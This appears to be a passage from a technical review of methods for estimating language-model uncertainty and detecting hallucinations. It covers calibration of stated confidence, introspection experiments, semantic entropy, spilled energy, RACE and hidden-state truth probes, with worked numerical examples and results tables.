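| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
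| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The predictor trained on trivia ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were less accurate than that ranking would suggest. On the last-word task, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, including questions the model could answer, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than it would have got by saying 50% every time. Training on more tasks helped, but the direction of the errors still varied. On the school maths problems, the predictor trained on trivia was mostly underconfident, and the one trained on four tasks was overconfident. A user with a new kind of question therefore can't tell whether to adjust P(IK) up or down without checking some answers.

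P(IK) also depends on what is in the prompt. For a question about which state set up a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. That rise is appropriate if the article is reliable. But when Kadavath and colleagues added hints to maths problems, even hints that led to a wrong answer raised P(IK) somewhat, though less than good hints did. A confidently worded document with a false date could presumably raise it too, as with the press release about the bridge.

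### Confidence stated in words

Companies that sell access to reasoning models often don't reveal the token probabilities, so users can't compute P(True) and have to ask the model to write out a number instead, called its *stated confidence*. The model produces this number the same way it produces any other text. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out that the number may reflect patterns in the training data, the phrasing of the prompt or the fluency of the reasoning just before it.

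In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model) to answer questions from five standard tests and give a confidence between 0 and 100 for each answer. The stated confidence was often above 85% even when the answer was wrong. Asking the models to think step by step, or to give several guesses with a confidence for each, made little difference.

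Calibration looked good on the two tests where the models got most questions right, and poor on the three harder ones. The correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error across the tests was −1 for the Gemini model and −0.69 for Claude, which was the best calibrated overall. We would expect such a correlation if a model's stated confidence barely changed. A model that always states 90% has a calibration error of zero on a test where it gets 90% right, and of 0.50 on a test where it gets 40% right. Its AUROC is 0.5 on both, because a constant can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell when it is wrong.

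All four models are well over a year old, and newer models may state their confidence differently. Indirect evidence suggests that overconfidence persists. When Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on AA-Omniscience in September 2026, about 28% of its answers were not fully correct. If it received the benchmark's original instruction to answer only when confident, its threshold for confidence was low.

### The effect of longer reasoning

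Thinking for longer doesn't always make a model better calibrated, even though it gives the model more chances to notice a problem. Mei and colleagues gave o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. This may be because reasoning can help a model work out a physics problem but can't supply a birthday it never learned.

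Their most telling result is that, with more reasoning, each model became more confident in its answers to the questions it got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence. From low to high reasoning, it rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and by two for Claude.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found a larger effect with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it measured how well the model predicted experts' confidence in scientific statements. On statements from the UN's climate panel, the model overstated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On statements about cancer risks, the overstatement grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens. This is good evidence that reasoning can make a model overstate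 how settled a question is, but it doesn't directly show that the model becomes overconfident about its own answers.

Asking a reasoning model for its "confidence" can mean two things. *CALIBER* (2026) separates them by asking for one number before the reasoning and another after it, and training each towards its own target. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the number before reasoning should be 0.6, because nothing yet distinguishes this attempt from the others. The number after reasoning should be close to 1 for the six correct attempts and close to 0 for the four incorrect ones. These are roughly verbal versions of P(IK) and P(True). Only the number given after the reasoning can serve as a score for a particular answer, but persuasive, mistaken reasoning can inflate it.

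### Rereading an answer without help

People often catch their own mistakes on a second reading. To test whether a model can too, Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning and answer to a second copy of the model, with no memory of the first session, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They used three prompts. One was neutral, one asked the model to look for flaws, and one asked for flaws but left out the confidence the first copy had stated.

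Average calibration error across the models rose slightly with the neutral prompt. With the two critical prompts, it fell on most of the hard tests, and the largest drop was on SimpleQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

The calibration figures alone don't establish Mei and colleagues' conclusion that critical rereading lets some models identify flaws in their reasoning. If a model gives ten answers, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and four are right, the calibration error is 0.50. If a critical prompt then makes the model lower every number to 60%, the error falls to 0.20, although the model hasn't identified a single mistake. To rule this out, one would have to check that confidence fell more for the wrong answers than for the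 right ones, which AUROC would show but calibration error doesn't. There is some sign of a general lowering of confidence, because the strictest prompt made calibration slightly worse on StrategyQA, the easiest of the three tests. Mei and colleagues also didn't ask the second copy for a new answer, so the experiment can't show whether rereading leads to corrections.

Rereading probably helps with some errors more than others. A model that subtracts 1815 from 1852 and gets 47 may well get 37 on a second attempt, but one that has learned the wrong year of birth will use that year both times. In the mortgage example, if the guidelines are still in the prompt, rereading them could reveal that the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.7, but a model working from memory has no text to check. ChatGPT approved many errors in its own biographies, as one would expect if most of them came from wrong facts it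 had learned.

### Self-knowledge or a hard-looking question

Low confidence can come from the model's own state, such as a failed attempt to recall a name. It can also come from the question, since an obscure engineer's birthday is obviously harder than the capital of France. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate the two sources using two models, A and B, with the same design and about the same ability but trained on different text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the models could answer. If P(IK) reflected only how hard a question was, a model's P(IK) shouldn't depend on which of the two could answer it.

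| Who could answer | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B but not A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model was more confident about the questions it could answer than about those it couldn't, by about six percentage points on average. This is some evidence of self-knowledge, but the difference is small.

In a further test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes as well as its own. B predicted its own successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but both models scored 0.863 when predicting A's. So another model with the same training data could predict A's successes as well as A could.

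That comparison matters because *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, by Song, Lederman and colleagues, proposes that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. The researchers asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one. For example, a model that infers a high temperature from its own erratic text has learned only what another reader could work out from the same text. By the same standard, A's P(IK) gives no sign of introspection and B's gives a slight sign.

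Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found the same problem in a test that is closer to factual belief. The test's designers gave a model a prompt that contradicted a fact it had learned, for example by naming Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. They measured from the hidden states how strongly the model represented each answer, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Correct predictions looked like introspection, but Singh and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to make them, using only the initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. For the strength of the learned fact, the classifiers were right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. Singh and colleagues suspect that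 the classifiers picked up how common the names are.

Current models seem to know little about their general abilities either. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments from December 2026 in which recent models underestimated themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on an index of overall capability. Letting the models search the web and run tests on themselves barely changed their estimates, and most of the changes came from working out how recent they were. Variengien suggests that the models' picture of themselves may come more from text about older models than from their own behaviour.

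Confidence based on how a question looks is still useful. Models make more errors about obscure people, so lower confidence about them will be right on average. This kind of confidence fails on questions that look easy but that the model gets wrong, as with Murakami and the Nobel Prize. To catch those errors, the model's reported confidence would have to depend on something in its internal state that differs between true and false beliefs.

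### Noticing a planted concept

There is some evidence that a model's reports can depend on its hidden states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this by changing the states directly, in an experiment known as *concept injection*, which Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the hidden state just before it replies.
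2. Subtract the average hidden state for other words. What remains is a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept of bread.
3. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its processing, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
4. While the model reads the question and answers, add the list of numbers to its hidden states at one layer.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, because a model that had already written about bread could have noticed the concept in its own text. With the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and Claude Opus 4 did about as well. With no injection, the standard Claude models reported a thought in none of 100 trials, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. A detector that catches 20%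 of cases with no false alarms has an AUROC of only 0.60.

To check whether the injection merely made the model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer is no. The model did not say yes more often. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot, though. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 trials suggested any awareness of the injection.

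Another of his experiments shows that the reports depend on hidden states and can be wrong. He forced the model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it called the word an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread earlier, it often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it.

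### The dispute over what the model notices

Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when its hidden states are unusual for the context. Singh and colleagues argue that detecting unusual states is a weaker ability than being aware of an injected thought, and that Lindsey's experiment can't distinguish the two because only the trials with injections were unusual. They added trials without injections in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept.

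Two openly available models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original task, but they also labelled many of the "obsessed" trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues offered a separate option for a manipulated prompt, Llama did about as well as chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original task isn't good evidence of introspection, not that the models lack it.

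Other results are more favourable to Lindsey. In *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters at first detected only 0.3% of concepts injected into its earlier context. After a prompt with accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by just 0.6%. Its answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, compared with about 3.2 bits for perfect identification. A mechanism that registers only that something is odd couldn't provide this information. Even when the model reported no injection, its hidden states contained signals of one, which faded in the last layers.

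In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Derek Shiller reviewed a year of this work, repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models, and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He also looked at how the results depend on models' tendency to deny having mental states because they identify as AI. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection, which generally weakens the case for it, but that there is still no definite answer.

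Shiller acknowledges a reply from Lindsey's side. Only developers can read and change the hidden states of the strongest candidates, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment on those models. The two most capable models did best in Lindsey's results, and weaker open models may fail for lack of ability. This does limit what the reviews can show, but it isn't evidence that the closed models are different. The reply is also less convincing after the results for Llama 3.1 70B, which Singh and colleagues report did substantially better than Claude on the original task but still couldn't tell an injection from an odd prompt. Shiller argues that researchers with access now have to show that their models differ, and that seems right. They could start by running the trials with manipulated prompts on Claude.

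Even complete success at detecting injected concepts would not show that a model can notice its own false beliefs. An injected concept doesn't fit its surroundings. For example, a pattern for bread appears while the model is answering a question about its own processing, and nothing in the text explains it. A false belief learned in training does fit. If a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and represents Murakami as the winner, nothing has disturbed its hidden states, and a perfect injection detector would correctly report no injection. The concept "bread" also can't be true or false, and Lindsey leaves the injection of whole statements to future work. A model could therefore report accurately that it believes Murakami won and still give no warning that the belief is false.

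## Comparing repeated answers for disagreement in meaning

A model that guesses "12 May" as an obscure engineer's birthday will probably give a different date if asked again. Repeated answers can therefore reveal uncertainty that the model doesn't report. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how far the answers differ in meaning, a quantity called *semantic entropy*. Comparing the answers' wording would treat "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as different, even though they mean the same thing.

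### Entropy over meanings

The method has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question, with enough randomness that an unsure model will vary what it answers.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, which means that if either is true, the other must be too. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability *p* of each group. The standard version uses the probabilities the model gave to the answers, and a simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers.
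4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and the ten answers split 7, 2 and 1.

| Meaning | Answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| It opened in 1932 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| It opened in 1929 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **Semantic entropy** | | | **0.80** |

The entropy is 0.80 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all ten years were the same and 2.30 if they were all different.

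This number describes the question as a whole, so it is 0.80 whether the user sees 1931 or 1929. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores the individual answer. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as looking for discrepancies between the main answer and the sampled ones. It would rate 1929 as more suspect than 1931. Like the D-Score, semantic entropy isn't a probability, so using it in the estimated score *E* requires a set of checked answers.

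The grouping step can go wrong too. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers gave 1 October 1998 while others gave just 1998. The method put the two dates in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

### How well it predicts errors

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and school maths problems (SVAMP), with 400 questions from each. They left out background passages because the models made too few errors with them. The six models were versions of LLaMA 2 Chat, Falcon Instruct and Mistral Instruct, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they also generated one answer with little randomness and checked it against a reference answer. They used AUROC to measure how well the entropy predicted whether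 this answer was wrong.

Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.691, a classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687, and P(True) scored 0.698. Measuring the disagreement directly worked better than asking the model to judge it, even though the P(True) prompt included the ten sampled answers and, where they fit, solved examples. But P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and these models are from 2023, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

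Farquhar and colleagues also adapted the method to longer text, using biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This entropy predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

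How well semantic entropy works depends heavily on the task. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 14 other methods. With Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 on TriviaQA but 0.48 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The other methods also did about as well as chance on MMLU with that model, so the problem isn't specific to semantic entropy.

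Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect what they call *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors learned from false training data, lies told for a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, and they state that the method "does not guarantee factuality".

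### When every answer is wrong in the same way

If a model names Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate ten times, all ten answers fall into one group. That group's *p* is 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten answers naming Fosse, the actual winner, would also give 0. Drawing more samples doesn't help if the model keeps giving the same answer.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this blind spot. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors where the sampled answers varied in meaning, using two question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 when the answers varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

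AUROC scores below 0.5 mean that the method tended to rate the errors as less suspect than correct answers. An error with zero entropy can at best tie with a correct answer. If all the errors and 80% of the correct answers have zero entropy, and ties count half, the AUROC is 0.40.

The problem probably gets worse as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on a set of science questions. Errors that varied became much less frequent as the models got larger, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, and therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors. In the detector tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The combined AUROC would be 0.80 if one error in five were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were.

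Not every self-consistent error is confident. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes a model's likeliest answers even more likely. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%. At that temperature, the wrong answer's probability rises to 94%, and 15 samples will all be wrong about 40% of the time. The original probabilities still reflect the model's uncertainty, which may partly explain why other methods did better than semantic entropy on these errors. P(True) had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75, and a probe trained on the same question set scored between 0.75 and 0.86. Both did worse on these errors than on errors that varied between samples.

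Other models can help because they often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes pooling the answers of several models before computing the entropy. If one model always names Murakami and two others always name Fosse, the pooled entropy is 0.64, although each model's own entropy is 0. But pooling relies on outside evidence, from models other than the one under test, and it fails when all the models have learned the same misconception.

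### Predicting the entropy from one answer

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as sampling one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no repeated sampling once a probe has been trained.

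To train the probe, the researchers generated one main answer to each question and stored a hidden state from it. They then sampled ten more answers, computed their semantic entropy and labelled it high or low. The probe learned to predict this label from the hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the labels come from how much the model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

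The probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. They worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the answer began, so a system could decline a question without generating anything. Some of the highest scores came from BioASQ, where the probe may have detected yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers. In a more convincing test, Kossen and colleagues added a helpful passage to each trivia question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had never been trained on prompts with passages.

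These probes predicted wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness when the questions resembled the training data. On new question sets with short answers, their AUROC was 0.08 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to predict from its hidden states than the correctness of its answer, which depends on facts outside the model. The probes still did worse than full sampling. They also miss the same kind of error, because a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would rate the Murakami answer as safe.

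### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, propose a score that needs neither repeated answers nor a trained probe. Before a model picks a token, it computes a number called a *logit* for every possible token. Let *z*ᵢ[*k*] be the logit of token *k* at step *i*, and let *x*ᵢ be the token the model picks. The probability of that token is

*P*(*x*ᵢ) = exp(*z*ᵢ[*x*ᵢ]) / Σₖ exp(*z*ᵢ[*k*])

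Minut and colleagues treat the logits as energies, a term from physics, where states with lower energy are more probable. On this reading, the text up to *x*ᵢ has an energy that one can compute in two ways, from the logit of *x*ᵢ at step *i* or from the sum over all tokens at the next step. *Spilled energy* is the difference:

Δ*E* = ln Σₖ exp(*z*ᵢ₊₁[*k*]) − *z*ᵢ[*x*ᵢ]

The last line of their published definition has the opposite sign, but this is the version that follows from the energies they define.

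Suppose a toy model with three tokens answers "Rome" with a logit of 5.0, and its logits at the next step are 4.8, 2.0 and 1.0. The log-sum-exp of the next-step logits is 4.88, so the spilled energy is 4.88 − 5.0 = −0.12. If the model instead answers "Sydney" with a logit of 1.0, and the next logits are 4.0, 3.0 and 2.0, the spilled energy is 4.41 − 1.0 = 3.41, which makes the answer much more suspect.

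Minut and colleagues argue that the difference should be zero in a model that gets the energies right, but they acknowledge that ordinary training doesn't require this. Adding 3 to every logit at the next step would leave all the probabilities unchanged but raise the spilled energy by 3. Two models that behave identically could therefore have different scores, so the method has to be justified by its results.

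They tested it on nine benchmarks and compared it with probes trained on each benchmark in turn. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Model | Spilled energy | Trained probes | Logit alone | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

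The scores behind these averages vary widely. For Mistral 7B Instruct, spilled energy scored 0.97 on one set of questions that require combining several facts, but about 0.50 on two sets that test what a word refers to. The probes' averages are low mainly because the probes do poorly on benchmarks they weren't trained on. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a probe trained on the same benchmark beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks. The comparison leaves out semantic entropy, so it doesn't show whether spilled energy or semantic entropy is better.

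The method has to find the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Rome", because punctuation and the first words of sentences often cause false alarms. Minut and colleagues report that restricting the score to the answer tokens improved it by about 24%.

Spilled energy also separated right from wrong answers to sums with 13-digit numbers, even when the wrong answers were off by 10 or less. However, the researchers inserted those errors themselves, and a wrong digit that the model wouldn't have written is probably easier to detect than the model's own mistake.

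In principle, logits could distinguish between two questions that both have zero semantic entropy. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) therefore combine logits with groups of answers that share a meaning, and they report better detection than with semantic entropy. But if a model learned a false fact as firmly as a true one, its logits might look the same for both.

### Comparing the reasoning as well

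A model that reasons before answering can give the same answer repeatedly for incompatible reasons. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a small DeepSeek model had to name the headquarters city of a company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four answers were New York, but the reasoning behind them named different companies, including Smith Barney and Ogilvy. New York may just have been the most likely guess for any large company.

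Their method, RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), compares a main output with five sampled ones. A small language model first condenses each chain of thought to the steps that lead to the answer. RACE then adds up four numbers, each of which is higher when the answer is more suspect:

- **Disagreement in reasoning.** A classifier estimates how likely each step of the main reasoning is to contradict each sampled chain of thought. Steps that matter more to the answer get more weight.
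- **Disagreement in answers.** This is a version of semantic entropy called SINdex, which also takes into account how similar the answers within each group are.
- **Mismatch between reasoning and answers.** The small model reads the main reasoning, and RACE measures how uncertain it is about the words of each sampled answer.
- **Unused material.** This is the share of names and other entities in the original reasoning that are missing from the condensed version. If it mentions ten and only four remain, the value is 0.6.

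The design follows an identity from information theory, in which the joint uncertainty of the reasoning and the answer equals the sum of their separate uncertainties minus the information they share. The first three numbers only roughly approximate those terms, and the fourth has no counterpart in the identity. The method weights all four equally for convenience. When Wang and colleagues tuned the weights on labelled answers, one model's AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.72 to 0.77, but the best weights differed between models and question sets.

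With equal weights, RACE had the highest AUROC in 27 of 28 tests across seven reasoning models and four question sets. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where semantic entropy scored 0.80 and RACE 0.77. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, RACE scored between 0.77 and 0.81, SelfCheckGPT between 0.67 and 0.75, and semantic entropy between 0.52 and 0.56.

Looking at the reasoning accounts for less than half of that gap over semantic entropy. SINdex, which looks only at the answers, scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on HotpotQA, and RACE improved on SINdex by about 0.036 on average across all 28 tests. When Wang and colleagues removed one part of RACE at a time on HotpotQA, leaving out the disagreement in reasoning lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03, while leaving out the unused material lowered it by less than 0.005.

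In a timing test, generating the extra outputs in parallel and scoring them took about 49% longer than producing a single answer. RACE gives one score for the final answer and doesn't identify which step is wrong. It can flag a guess like New York, where the reasons keep changing, but not a false fact that appears in every chain of thought. If a model always gives the mortgage threshold as 0.7 instead of 0.6, its sampled reasoning will be consistent and support its answer, so RACE is unlikely to flag it.

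## Reading truth from hidden states, and an audit of the results

When a model gives the same false answer for the same reasons every time, its outputs show little sign of the error. Its hidden states might still differ from those that produce a true answer, and a probe could learn to detect the difference. Researchers have reported high scores for such probes since 2023, but a 2026 audit suggests that many high scores in this field came from flaws in the tests.

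### Training a probe on true and false statements

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) is an early probe that is still in use. *LUMOS* (2026), for example, applies it to each option in a multiple-choice question and picks the option with the highest score. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built it in four steps:

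1. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables. The row for hydrogen gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and swapping in a value from another row gives a false statement with the number 34.
2. They fed each statement to a language model and recorded the hidden state of the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers, at one of five layers.
3. They trained a small neural network, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, to turn that list into a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
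4. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

Half of the statements were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With OPT-6.7B, the probe was right 71% of the time at the best layer, the 20th of 32. With Llama 2 7B, it was right 83% of the time at the 16th layer, ranging from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell also trained the same kind of classifier on text representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. That classifier was right only 54% of the time, so the wording of the statements revealed little about which ones were true. OPT was also right about 54% of the time when asked directly, with a few solved examples.

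The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written itself, reaching at most 64%, partly because it rated about 70% of them as true when only about half were. Raising the cut-off for "true" from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%, but choosing that cut-off required sentences that people had already checked. Azaria and Mitchell suspect that the model's own sentences were vaguer, so their truth was less clear-cut. Another reason may be that a false sentence the model wrote can agree with what it has learned, whereas a false statement from a shuffled table usually conflicts with it.

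Despite the paper's title, the experiment tested for falsehood rather than lying, because OPT had no incentive to mislead anyone. The labels came from tables and human checkers, so SAPLMA relies on outside evidence during training but needs none to score a new claim.

### Reading the tokens that carry the answer

Many later probes are linear, which makes them simpler than SAPLMA's network. A linear probe multiplies each number *h* in the hidden state by a learned weight *w*, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total *s* into a probability:

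*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

If a hidden state were just two numbers, 2 and −1, and the probe had learned weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.1, the total would be 1.0 and the probability 0.73.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to detect errors in free-form answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that how well a probe works depends heavily on which token it reads. If a model writes that the capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city, the answer is "Hartford", but earlier probes often read the last token of the whole text. They used a language model to find the words that give the answer, then read the hidden state there. The table shows the AUROC for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia questions, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (Winobias) and maths problems.

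| Method | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Lowest logit within the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), applied to the answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first row gives reason for caution about the others, because the probe scored 0.76 on trivia before the model had written a word. It was probably detecting, at least in part, which questions the model tends to get wrong. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) points out that this raises the usual AUROC, which compares answers to different questions.

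Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each and gets nine answers wrong on the hard question and one wrong on the easy one. A detector that gives every answer to the hard question a suspicion rating of 0.9, and every answer to the easy one 0.1, has an AUROC of 0.90. But it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either question. Sharma and colleagues therefore also compute the AUROC within each question, where this detector would get 0.5. They also put all the answers to a question in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise a detector can score well by memorizing the question.

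A second experiment by Orgad and colleagues avoids the problem and is the best evidence for probes. They sampled 30 answers to each question and chose the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy on all three kinds of task. The gain was small on questions the model mostly got right, but it sometimes reached 30 to 40 percentage points on questions the model mostly got wrong or where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common. A majority vote would usually fail when most answers share the same error, so the probe must have picked up something other than how often each answer appeared.

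Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode which answer is correct and still keep writing a wrong one. Their experiment supports a slightly narrower claim, because the probe compared hidden states from separate attempts and could choose the right answer only if the model had written it at least once. If a model names Murakami as the 2023 Nobel laureate in all 30 attempts, the probe has no better answer to select, though it could still give Murakami a low rating.

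Whether it would do so is less certain. Orgad and colleagues trained other probes to use the hidden states of a single answer to predict the pattern across all 30. These probes recognised questions with more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. The probes that Tan and colleagues tested on self-consistent errors did better, but they only had to separate those errors from correct answers.

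### Truth or familiar wording

A probe for general use should work on questions unlike those in its training data. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Few did better than reading the logits of the answer, though most had an AUROC above 0.5, which could suggest a general signal of truth. Orgad and colleagues also scored the probes generously. If a probe's ratings were backwards on a new dataset, with an AUROC of 0.3, they counted it as 0.7. That makes sense when asking whether any signal is present, but a user without labels wouldn't know to reverse the ratings.

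Some probes did transfer between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues infer that models represent several kinds of correctness instead of just one. If so, a reality-alignment score would need different probes for, say, the dates and the arithmetic in one answer, and a way to choose between them.

Changing the prompt can bring these signals closer together. In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) computed a "truthfulness direction" for each topic by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. They compared the directions for different topics using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the similarity between cities and inventions rose from 0.25 to 0.85 when the prompt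 asked whether the statement was correct. Their method, PRISM, trains probes on hidden states from such prompts. This may work because the hidden state then contains the model's answer about whether the statement is correct. If so, the method has something in common with P(True) and may also fail on facts that the model has learned wrongly.

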